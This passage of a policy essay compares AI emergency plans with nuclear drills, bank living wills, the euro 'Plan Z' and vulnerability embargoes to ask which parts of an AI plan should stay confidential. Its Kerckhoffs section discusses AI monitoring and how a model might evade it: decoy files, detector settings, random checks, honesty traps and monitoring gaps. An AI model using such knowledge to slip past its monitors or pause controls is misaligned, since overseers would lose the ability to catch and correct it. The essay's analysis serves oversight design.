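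FEMA publishes its grading criteria in advance. In 2001 FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness* replaced 34 exercise objectives with six areas of evaluation. Responders therefore know what FEMA will judge but not what will happen during the exercise. A bad exercise can lead FEMA to withdraw approval from a state or local plan, a decision it makes using its published planning standards. The British government, by contrast, published its report on Exercise Cygnus only after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun.

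The American system still depends on an assumption that exercises cannot test. The NRC can license a reactor even if a state or county refuses to take part in planning, provided the operator has made a sustained effort to win its cooperation and has an adequate plan of its own. The NRC then presumes that in a real accident officials would do their best and generally follow the operator's plan. That may be true, but these officials would have had no practice. No American plant has declared a General Emergency since the NRC introduced the scale, so there has been no full evacuation under these rules either.

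### How far a reactor resembles an AI model

AI developers and governments could copy much of this directly. They could publish a scale of emergencies with defined signs, keep security details confidential, and keep exercise scenarios secret only until the exercise ends. CISA did nearly the opposite in 2024, when it released the scenario of its first AI exercise but no after-action report.

The nuclear rule is also stricter than state AI laws about what happens before full operation. An operator may load fuel and test a reactor at up to 5 percent of full power before federal agencies have reviewed the emergency plans for the surrounding area, but the NRC must first approve the plan for the site. The nearest equivalent to this testing in AI is internal deployment. No American state requires a regulator to approve anything before a developer starts using a new model internally.

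The four-level scale is harder to copy for AI. Engineers know that a reactor without power will overheat and roughly in what order things will fail, so they can list the warning signs years ahead. Researchers have not agreed on the sequence of events in a loss of control of an AI system. A 10-mile zone makes sense for a reactor because it stays where it is, but a stolen or self-copied model could be in several countries within hours.

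For less familiar reactor designs, the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (Federal Register, 2023) lets operators meet a performance standard instead of the 16 planning standards. They must show in drills and exercises that they can respond effectively, and the size of the 10-mile zone can change with the danger. If the zone doesn't extend past the site boundary, the usual requirements for offsite emergency plans don't apply. This approach is probably the better model for AI, since it tests a response without requiring the regulator to predict every accident. But the size of the zone still depends on estimates of how much radioactive material could escape and how far it could travel, and AI has no comparable calculation.

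Nuclear operators also have different incentives from AI developers. A power company loses money when it shuts down a reactor, but it does not fear that a rival will use the pause to gain a permanent lead. It also needs a licence to run the reactor. AI developers need no licence, and many fear being overtaken, so they have more to lose from a published plan that would stop work, and they can abandon it more easily.

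### Living wills

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires large banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills". A living will describes how a bank could go through bankruptcy quickly without damaging the rest of the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, review the plans under a joint rule, *Resolution Plans Required*, first issued in 2011.

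The current rule, which eCFR reproduces, requires a bank to take into account that it may fail during a severe downturn, whose details the Federal Reserve supplies. The bank may not count on extraordinary government support. It must divide its plan into a public section, whose contents the rule lists, and a confidential section, for which it can request confidential treatment under the exemptions in freedom of information law.

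| Subject | Public section | Rest of the full plan |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | An outline, including the range of possible buyers | Specific steps, assumptions and how long each step would take |
| Money | Overall assets, liabilities, capital and main sources of funding | What each important part of the bank would need during the failure |
| Trading | A description of derivatives and hedging | Major trading partners, and whether the failure of one could bring down the bank |
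| Weaknesses | No requirement | Obstacles that could stop the plan from working, and planned repairs |

The outline gives lenders and possible buyers an idea of what would happen to the bank. The confidential part contains commercial secrets and the bank's own list of reasons the plan might fail. Depositors who read that list when the bank was in trouble might withdraw their money. An AI developer's list of ways around its monitoring deserves similar protection, though for a different reason, since an attacker or a model could use it.

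Regulators read both sections and can force changes. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC agree that a plan is not credible, the bank normally has 90 days to submit a better one. If the bank fails to do so, they can impose stricter capital requirements or limit its growth. After two more years without an adequate plan, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

### What regulators found wrong

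Regulators found weaknesses in the 2023 plans of four of the eight largest American banks. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024) reports a "shortcoming", a weakness that raises questions about whether the plan is feasible, at Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. The FDIC judged Citigroup's plan not credible, a more serious finding called a "deficiency", but the Federal Reserve found only a shortcoming. Under the agencies' rules, the milder finding stands when they disagree.

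The problems mostly involved derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. According to Fortune (2024), JPMorgan could not update some economic conditions when calculating the capital its plan would need, and Goldman's plan did not fully capture the complexity of its derivatives. NBC Connecticut quotes the regulators' conclusion that Citigroup's ability to unwind its derivatives had "material limitations" under conditions different from those in its plan. The regulators tested the bank under conditions it had not chosen, whereas AI companies mostly design their own tests.

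The regulators publish a feedback letter to each bank. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) announced that the four banks had fixed their derivatives problems. It also said that the agencies had found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans, which covered the eight American banks and 56 foreign ones. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026) reports that FDIC board member Jonathan Gould abstained from the vote to release the letters because he saw problems in the planning process.

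This arrangement partly answers the complaint that nobody can check a confidential channel. The public does not see Citigroup's positions, but it knows that regulators read the plan, disagreed about it, demanded a fix and later accepted one. California's emergency office has no duty to publish a verdict on any developer's confidential summaries, but it could adopt that duty without revealing trade secrets.

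The bank regulators' review process would be too slow for AI. The regulators have up to 12 months to respond to a plan, and their letters on the July 2025 plans came out more than ten months later. In less than eight months of 2026, AI models progressed from AISI's small test network to its hardest one. Feedback on an AI developer's plan would need to arrive in weeks.

### What happened in 2023

Three large American banks, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, failed in 2023. None was among the eight largest, whose living wills have not yet been used. The FDIC has a separate planning rule for individual insured banks, which covers how it would run or sell a bank it had taken over.

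The failures offer little evidence that such planning helped. *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (Hill, 2025), a speech by FDIC head Travis Hill, describes how Silicon Valley Bank and Signature lost deposits and value after they failed. The FDIC had moved their business into bridge banks, which operate temporarily while it looks for a buyer. Its computer model for comparing bids often took days to produce an answer. The FDIC also had to repay $273 billion that the failed banks had borrowed from the Federal Reserve, and the penalty interest alone cost about $1 billion.

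Hill wants the FDIC to aim to sell a failed bank over a weekend. That depends less on a written strategy than on whether the bank can quickly open an electronic data room where bidders can inspect its accounts. Hill has also argued that the FDIC needs to know whom to call when a bank fails, but that being able to produce a correct list of key employees that day is more useful than having a list in an old plan. He is not a neutral judge, since he had long been sceptical of detailed plans and dissented from the 2024 rule that expanded them. Still, his point about lists would apply to any emergency protocol, including OpenAI's.

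The collapse of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse in the same year illustrated how a plan that is sound in its authors' field could still fail on a point that specialists in another field would have noticed. Its regulators had the option of a bail-in, which makes bondholders absorb a bank's losses. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned at the time of legal challenges under American securities law. Swiss authorities instead arranged a sale to the rival bank UBS, so the bail-in was never tested.

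In June 2026 the FDIC proposed a much shorter rule for individual banks. According to a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), the proposal would abolish the public section, the test of whether a plan is credible, and the requirement to write up hypothetical failures. It would also drop the tests of banks' capabilities, although a separate proposal would adjust insurance charges for banks that prove they can fill a data room in time. The data room is a good thing to test, but without the public section and the credibility verdict, outsiders could not tell whether the system works. The largest banks' living wills would keep their public section for now, though Hill expects to discuss changes to that process as well (*Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*).

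Banks are an easier case than AI developers. Bankruptcy courts already exist, and regulators have handled many failures. The FDIC can take control of a failed bank and keep it running, while no American agency has an equivalent power over an AI company. An AI developer that adopts a strict plan alone may also lose ground to competitors, whereas the large banks all write their plans under the same rules, so none is put at a disadvantage by taking the exercise seriously.

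### Plan Z

In both fields, at least the existence of emergency plans is public. The strongest case for hiding even that comes from the euro crisis. In January 2012 officials began detailed preparations, called Plan Z, for Greece to leave the currency. *Inside Europe's Plan Z* (Spiegel, 2014), a *Financial Times* investigation, found that about two dozen people worked on the plan at the European Commission, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Central Bank (ECB), where the bank's president, Mario Draghi, had set up a task force.

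The participants exchanged no emails about their work, and the teams hid it even from one another. They left out Greek officials for fear of leaks. Draghi's predecessor, Jean-Claude Trichet, had barred any discussion of a Greek exit at the ECB, because even a hint that the bank was considering one might bring it about.

For example, a Greek saver might have €10,000 in the bank. If Greece left the euro, the government would convert her deposit into a new currency that, according to a later version of the plan, would lose about half its value at once. If she puts the chance of an exit at 2 percent, her expected loss from leaving the money in the bank is €100 (0.02 × 0.5 × €10,000). She may prefer that to keeping €10,000 under a mattress. If she then reads that the ECB has a secret plan for an exit and raises her estimate to 10 percent, the expected loss becomes €500, and withdrawing the money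 looks worthwhile even though she still thinks an exit is unlikely.

Other savers would make the same calculation. Greek banks already depended on emergency loans from the country's central bank, for which they had to pledge collateral. Mass withdrawals would have forced them to borrow more until they ran out of acceptable collateral or became insolvent, and the ECB's rules would then have forbidden further lending. An ECB official told Spiegel that this would "kill the country within hours". Greece could have reopened its banks only by issuing its own money, so the withdrawals would have caused the exit from the euro that savers feared.

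On Friday 15 June 2012, two days before an election that the anti-bailout party Syriza might have won, Greeks withdrew more than €3 billion, about 1.5 percent of the country's annual output. At that rate the country would have run out of banknotes in a day or two. No leak had caused the withdrawals, but Greece had few banknotes left to cover any more that a leak could have caused. Syriza came second, and the officials never used the plan.

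A living will does not have this effect because the law requires every large bank to have one, so having one is not a sign that a particular bank is in trouble. European leaders, however, had insisted that nobody could leave the euro, and revealing Plan Z would have shown that they did not fully believe it. A routine exit plan for every member might have been less alarming, but it would also have undermined the claim that the currency was permanent.

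### What emerged later, and what the secrecy cost

Keeping the plan secret eventually required misleading the public. In April 2013 a journalist asked Draghi whether a plan existed in case a country left the euro. *Introductory statement to the press conference* (Draghi and Constâncio, 2013), the ECB's transcript, records that he replied, "There is no plan B." He may have meant that Europe had no acceptable alternative to the euro, but listeners could reasonably take it as a denial. Spiegel's article appeared 13 months later.

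At the same press conference, Draghi argued for openness about who bears a bank's losses. He blamed the disorder of the Cyprus rescue partly on "the lack of ex ante rules known to all parties." The two positions are compatible because savers can adjust calmly to a general rule published in quiet times, but not to news of a specific plan in the middle of a crisis.

Officials became more open in 2015, when Greece came close to default again. In March, the head of the eurozone's finance ministers confirmed in an interview that contingency plans existed, according to *Existence of contingency plan for capital controls in Greece* (Grammatikakis, 2015), a question to the Commission from a Greek member of the European Parliament. In April, a Finnish finance ministry memo about a Greek exit leaked to the newspaper *The Times*, according to Protothema's article *The Times*. Savers withdrew large sums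 that spring, but the failing bailout talks are enough to explain the withdrawals, so the episode doesn't show how much harm a leak does by itself.

On 7 July the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, announced that it had "a Grexit scenario prepared in detail". Bloomberg's *Greece Pointed to Exit Door as European Leaders Harden Tone* (2015) described this as a dramatic break with years of denial. The Greek government had closed the banks and limited withdrawals more than a week earlier, so savers could no longer start a bank run, and the main reason for secrecy had gone. Juncker also had a reason to speak, because the announcement put pressure on Greece to accept a deal.

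Two Greek journalists, Dendrinou and Varvitsioti, published the contents in a 2019 book. In an extract, *The EU Had to Plan for Worst*, they report that the Commission had filed its 2012 plan under the title "Croatia's Accession to the European Union". Spiegel's source had said that no single Plan Z document existed, but both accounts could be true if the Commission kept its own file. Croatia had joined the EU by 2015, so officials named the 157-page update after Albania instead. They expected Greece to have no new physical money for two weeks and no proper new banknotes for at least eight or nine months. About two million people would have needed immediate help with food, medicine and other basics.

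The secrecy weakened the plan. The switch would have needed new Greek laws and changes to the Greek central bank's computers, yet in 2012 the planners could not ask the people who would have had to make them. The secrecy was meant to keep savers from starting a run, but it also shut out parliaments that might have found mistakes or objected to the whole idea. When the Commission's president at the time, José Manuel Barroso, offered to show the plan to the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, she took his word that it existed. Her officials worried that the German parliament could request a written copy and that they would have to hand it over.

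Officials could not safely publish an outline and hold back the details, as banks do, because the danger was that people would learn the plan existed. An AI plan's existence needs to be kept secret only where people's reaction to the news could bring about the emergency.

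## Which parts of a plan need to be confidential

European officials hid Plan Z because news of it could have started the bank run they feared. Companies and governments that plan for AI emergencies more often justify secrecy by the risk that attackers will use the details, that developers will game the thresholds, or that rivals will copy the methods. Each risk justifies withholding something, but usually less, and for less time, than a plan's owners would like.

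### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

Computer security has the most settled rules for keeping information secret temporarily. A researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software could publish it, which would let attackers use it before a fix exists, or stay silent, which would leave everyone exposed to the next person who finds it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers and agrees with them on a date to make it public. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw is under an embargo. On that date, the maintainers release the fix with an explanation, so that users can protect themselves as soon as attackers learn about the flaw.

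Researchers who report a security flaw usually set a deadline, because without one the maintainer may keep putting off the fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days and then publishes the details even if there is no fix.

In October 2026 an embargo failed on two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. The flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in, and the maintainers planned to publish the fixes on Thursday 22 October. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, describes how the secret came out two days early. A warning posted on the forum Hacker News soon disappeared, but screenshots had already spread. A picture of an attack tool called PHP2Shell also leaked, and the security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The maintainers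 brought the release forward by a day. A forum user who broke the embargo later claimed not to have known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

The leak accurately conveyed how serious the flaws were but got most of the details wrong. For a day, people who ran websites knew they were in danger but not what to do. They shared one configuration setting as the cure, and nobody mentioned the stopgap that would have helped. An embargo therefore needs its own contingency plan, with a statement ready to publish as soon as the secret gets out.

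Whether the embargo was protecting anyone by then depends on what attackers already knew. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attempts to use the flaws from 17 October, four days before the fix. If that is right, the embargo was keeping website owners from learning about flaws that some attackers already knew. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software company Chainguard, cited reports of attacks to explain why it shipped fixes before the embargo ended. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up and that Lorenc made the wrong decision. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) supports a later start, since the company's decoy servers received their first suspicious request on the evening of 20 October, about 16 hours before the fix. But OffSeq runs only a few decoys and could easily have missed earlier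 attacks.

An embargo is also harder to keep when more people know the secret. If each person has an independent 99 percent chance of keeping it, ten people will keep it about 90 percent of the time and a hundred people about 37 percent of the time. But a small group can be worse. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a few of PHP's maintainers had known about the bug for two years, during which it stayed secret and unfixed.

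An AI developer that finds a way around its own monitoring is in the same position as PHP's maintainers. It has good reason to keep the method from the public until it has a fix, but it should tell any other developer whose models have the same weakness. The embargo should end on a fixed date, or earlier if someone is seen using the method.

### Flaws that take years to fix

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography that its models had helped to find. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and one on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so publication gave attackers nothing, and it let outsiders check the work. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK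 attack is very easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is subtler, and checking it takes formal proofs and expert readers.

Later findings were more dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had been in private talks with the Trump administration since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

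*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the government went public first, on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA, which protects American government communications and breaks other countries' codes, urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that use different mathematics and do not have the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Both companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

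This case differs from PHP because the fix is slow. A website can install a patch in minutes, but banks, browsers, phones and government networks will need years to replace their cryptography. Someone can also record encrypted messages today and decrypt them after a breakthrough. Waiting to announce the problem until everyone had fixed it would not have worked, since most people would not have started. The companies and the government therefore shared the remedy but kept the details of the flaw confidential. An engineer can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, so the public lost little that it needed to protect itself.

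Anyone could run the HAWK code, but only a small group can test the assurance that there is no immediate threat. The companies could partly fix this by showing the results to a few independent cryptographers and letting them publicly confirm or dispute that assurance.

The NSA reportedly wanted to restrict the research itself as well as keep its findings secret. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the agency had asked both companies weeks earlier to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. According to sources in a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had also stopped in November. The agency was considering whether to require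 security clearances for such work and to demand to see any significant findings first.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers must disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, particularly when others need time to respond, but treats this as separate from slowing discovery. She argues that people come to trust a cipher after it survives attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical result will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but most cryptographers would recognise the argument.

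The facts mostly support her. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and a third was making progress, so others could probably do the same. Even so, a pause might help if the next laboratory is a year behind, because the migration would be a year further along by the time it caught up. VandeHei also mentions intelligence officials' fear that China could steal the companies' work, which could include a half-finished attack. These points justify a limited pause on turning a known weakness into a working attack, but not an indefinite halt to cryptography research, much of which makes ciphers stronger.

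In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, and do not mention a pause. If the reports are accurate, the companies were endorsing an argument against something they had already agreed to do, and people who read only the statement would have misunderstood what was happening.

The NSA's role raises a further problem because coordinated disclosure rests on the assumption that whoever hears first wants the flaw fixed, and an agency that breaks codes may prefer to leave it open. In this case the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, which counts against that suspicion. But a standing rule should not depend on the agency's good behaviour, so the organisations told first should include one that works only on defence. According to VandeHei, the companies also informed the government's Center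 for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models.

### Defences, and Kerckhoffs's test

A published account of a developer's security would help someone planning to steal a model's weights, and it would also help a model trying to avoid its monitors. Because developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, a published description of a monitoring system may end up in the training data of the models it is supposed to watch. A developer can filter such documents out of its own data, but it cannot stop other developers from including them, and it cannot withdraw a document once people have copied it.

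The classic objection to relying on a secret design comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, who argued in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can change a key quickly but may need years to replace its equipment. Design secrets also tend to leak, since everyone who uses a system has to know something about how it works. Designers who rely on such secrets may already have lost that protection, and they miss criticism that would have shown them their mistakes.

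A plan's owner can apply Kerckhoffs's test by asking what would happen if an opponent read the whole document. Some measures would work just as well. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the person who carries out an order to pause training should have no contact with the model while on that duty, so the model cannot talk them out of it. Even if the model knew the rule, it would still be unable to talk to them. OpenAI's rule that staff must pause a suspicious run unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false also works when public, because it depends on speed and not on surprise.

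Other measures fail the test completely. A decoy file that only an intruder would open is useless once the intruder knows which file it is. The same problem applies to the exact sensitivity of a detector, the schedule of random checks and the contents of a trap that tests a model's honesty. A developer should treat these details like the keys in Kerckhoffs's principle, keeping them secret and changing them often.

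Weaknesses in monitoring are an intermediate case. Kerckhoffs wrote about ciphers, for which a design with no known weakness is a realistic hope. Detectors of AI misbehaviour always miss something, and their designers cannot fix every gap quickly. Keeping a gap secret is a poor defence, but it may be the only one until the fix is ready. The developer should not keep the gap secret permanently, and someone independent should know how large it is.

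A plan hidden from the public may still be readable by the model it concerns, because companies now let models work as agents on the internal systems where emergency plans and descriptions of monitors are stored. The operational part of a plan should therefore be kept where agents cannot read it. Staff may need a paper copy or a separate network during an incident anyway.

### Thresholds that people can game

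In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling uses the example of a child forbidden to go into the water to show how people get past a limit in steps too small to punish. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades about, and eventually his parents are calling him back from the deep end.

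Published thresholds for AI encourage the same behaviour. A company whose largest training run stops just short of 10²⁶ operations is not covered by the disclosure laws in any of the three American states that have them. A company could also split dangerous abilities between two models so that neither crosses a threshold alone. If a careful developer publishes exactly where it will stop, its rivals can work out how long they have to catch up.

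Keeping the threshold secret would do very little to prevent cheating, because the developer, who is most tempted to cheat, writes the threshold and already knows it. Secrecy would also shut out the people most likely to notice cheating. Larsen and colleagues could show how a developer might cheat on a loss limit only because Pachocki had proposed the limit openly. A company could also move a secret threshold without anyone objecting, whereas readers noticed when Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before a release.

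The test behind the threshold is a better candidate for secrecy. If a developer trains its models on the questions, their scores show little about what they can do elsewhere. OpenAI had this doubt about Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench. An outside tester can avoid the problem by keeping the questions from the developer until testing day. The public can still know the test's subject and pass mark, and the tester can publish old questions after replacing them.

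Using several triggers also makes them harder to game. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that staff report to project leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Someone who avoids one trigger will probably set off another. She would also set the reporting threshold well below the pause threshold, so that a measurement error near the reporting threshold leads to a meeting rather than a disaster.

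Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025 that the developers' own thresholds were often too vague, and that none specified both the tests and the scores that would trigger a response. Some defend vagueness as a way to prevent gaming, because nobody can deliberately stop just short of a threshold they don't know. This works when one party sets the threshold and another might cross it, as when a government does not tell an enemy exactly what would start a war. A company that sets a vague threshold for itself can decide afterwards that it has not crossed it.

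### Panic and races

AI planners could use the reasoning behind Plan Z to argue that news of a loss-of-control plan would cause panic buying, or that news of a capability jump would make other companies and countries speed up their own AI development.

The PHP and cryptography cases offer some evidence about panic. In October the PHP flaws set off a worldwide rush to install patches, according to *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026). In *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), Irei later asked whether the security industry had faced an emergency or overreacted. In December the announcement about weakened cryptography set off a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, according to Reuters. It also prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their moves to stronger encryption.

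None of this looks much like the Greek bank run. A saver who withdraws money weakens the bank, but a website owner who rushes to install a patch doesn't make other websites easier to attack. Bitcoin's value depends partly on its cryptography, so some of its fall may have been a reasonable response to bad news. Google and Mozilla made the change the NSA wanted. The announcement had downsides, but people mostly reacted by protecting themselves.

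Silence did not keep people calm either. Rumours were already circulating online that Anthropic had broken RSA, one of the main encryption methods on the internet, and neither the companies nor the government had published anything that could correct them. In the PHP case, the people with the right information were under an embargo during the hours when wrong information spread fastest. A short delay gives officials time to prepare advice, but a long one lets speculation spread uncorrected.

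The fear that disclosure will start a race applies more to discoveries than to plans. A rival who learns that something is possible knows that working on it can succeed, even without knowing the method. Laboratories around the world now know, for example, that AI can find weaknesses in cryptography that experts had trusted for decades. If a company announces what it will do when a model crosses a threshold, rivals don't learn whether such a model is possible or how to build it. Announcing that a model has crossed the threshold is more sensitive because it reveals how far ahead the company is.

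A company can reasonably delay that announcement by a few days to tell the government, secure the model and prepare an explanation. OpenAI needed one day for Astra. Most AI plans, such as one to shut down a data centre, would not need the complete secrecy of Plan Z, though a plan to close a particular bank after an AI-driven market crash might.

### Trade secrets and state secrets

Companies have methods worth stealing, and a full account of how a developer measures its own progress might help a rival progress faster. Anthropic gave this reason for removing much of the evidence from METR's assessment of its research. Even a critic of the company might agree, since people who fear a capability jump don't want the methods that could produce one to spread.

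Companies also benefit from hiding evidence that makes them look careless, and readers cannot tell those redactions from ones that protect trade secrets. Trade secrecy justifies withholding material from competitors, but not from a regulator or a reviewer who has promised confidentiality. Banks, for example, show their supervisors plans that they would never show each other. The case for secrecy also weakens with time. If leading developers are only a few months apart, as Amodei believes, a method is unlikely to remain a valuable secret for more than a year or so. A rule that every redaction lapses after 12 months unless the company explains why it still matters would add little work and would discourage unnecessary redactions.

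Governments also need to protect their intelligence sources. Suppose an American plan includes the step "if China begins training a model above a certain size, call an emergency meeting". Publishing that step may be harmless, but explaining how Washington would find out could reveal a satellite's abilities or expose an informant. Intelligence agencies have to protect such sources for as long as they use them, often for decades. The part that needs secrecy is how officials would know that a trigger had been met, and usually not the trigger or the response.

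Secrecy about intelligence tends to spread to the rules around it. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public realises, and sometimes slows them. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and finds it unclear why officials keep it secret, though he thinks the government's handling of the cryptography problem is smart. An agency can check models in private and still publish the standards it applies and the number of models it has stopped. If that information is secret, nobody can tell whether the agency treats companies equally, or whether a company that claims to have paused voluntarily really did.

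In a podcast quoted by Reuters, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it, and said officials were right to decide who sees what and when. He has a point about encryption, because military communications depend on it. But the proposed rules would do more than keep a finding quiet. Governments often require clearances from company staff who work on secret contracts, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The United States tried to control advanced encryption programs in the 1990s and failed. Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them, so even the companies affected may not know how binding they are.

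### Promises that only work in public

Some parts of a plan need to be public to work, although the arguments so far treat publication as a drawback that a plan's owner accepts in return for outside criticism. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person can sometimes gain by giving up options, because others will then adjust to what they know that person must do. The others have to learn of the commitment before they choose. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not announced it yet.

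An if-then commitment can influence rivals in the same way. Two developers, A and B, each have to choose between pausing and racing. For each of them, the outcomes are worth the following:

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing is worth | 3 | 0 |
| Racing is worth | 4 | 1 |

Without commitments, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. But suppose A has resolved to pause if B pauses and to race if B races. B now gets 3 by pausing and 1 by racing, so B should pause. If A keeps this resolution secret, B still expects A to race, compares 0 for pausing with 1 for racing, and races too, so the commitment has no effect even though A meant it.

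The example leaves out several practical difficulties. B must believe A, each must be able to see whether the other has paused, A must find out quickly enough to respond, and there are more than two developers. Anthropic's current policy still includes a promise of roughly this form. The company commits to delay if all its leading rivals can show that their models are safe enough and Anthropic cannot. That promise could affect a rival's decision only because Anthropic published it.

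Schelling's argument covers only part of a plan. To influence B, A must reveal what would trigger its pause, what it would then stop doing and why B should believe it. B does not need A's passwords, its detector settings or the names of the staff on duty. The argument also does not apply to steps that aim only to contain an accident, because these can work even if outsiders know nothing about them. But any part of a plan meant to persuade a competitor, a foreign government or a customer cannot do so while it stays secret.

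Proving that A has paused is harder, because the evidence may include trade secrets that A is entitled to protect. A reviewer whom both sides trust could confirm the pause without publishing the evidence.

### A single secret project

The least open approach would have the government handle the whole problem internally. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the United States might run a single project to build AGI under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should, but she suggests safety measures in case it does.

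Her project would prepare detailed response plans for crises such as the discovery that the risks are unacceptable, threats of military action by another country, an adversary's development of AGI, theft of the model's weights, and an attempt by insiders to seize power. The closest existing model is the American plan for nuclear war, which officials work out in detail long before anyone might need it. The nuclear plan's existence is public, but its contents are among the country's most closely guarded secrets.

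The project would have a fast internal alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse models it on CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president that dates from 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. In the AI version, even a junior member of the technical staff could halt a training run. A written justification might be due within the hour, and the project's board would decide whether to continue a long pause. The president could also order a halt, but the order would have to go through a designated person on site because the data centre would be cut off from outside networks.

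A secret project would still be under some outside control. Congress would give the board, made up of civilians with expertise in AI risk, legal power to approve or block the training of larger models. An inspector general, who investigates a government body from within, could examine the project. Under existing law, the Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets the reports within 60 days, without material that would threaten national security. Staff could dissent through a protected channel, with a representative to keep them anonymous.

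A government project of this kind has one advantage over today's companies, which Hastings-Woodhouse points out: it could apply a single set of pause thresholds, and no domestic rival could gain by ignoring them. It would also have nearly all the problems Kokotajlo warned about, and the officials who decide what to redact would belong to the same government as the people being inspected. The board's members would be well informed, but anyone who disagreed with all of them would have to do so as an insider.

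Even this design, the most secret proposal available, needs an open part, because outsiders have to see the verification methods meant to convince them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate team to develop ways of verifying international agreements, such as inspections and controls built into chips. She would place it outside the core project, with less stringent clearances, and let it work with other countries, because the verification technology is less sensitive than the models. Schelling's reasoning also supports this openness, since a pause that Beijing cannot detect will not persuade Beijing to pause.

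### Outsiders who can see the rest

Most reasons for secrecy concern attackers, competitors and the general public. Few apply to a careful outsider who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to give such people access.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had access to the company much like that of its own staff. It compared them to bank examiners, the government inspectors who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to what METR's staff publish, but it cannot veto publication. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), and Transluce and Goodfire (which study the inner workings of AI systems).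 Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Letting outsiders read withheld material can work. For example, after METR's October review of Anthropic's Risk Report, readers could lower their confidence in the company's monitoring without seeing the withheld details.

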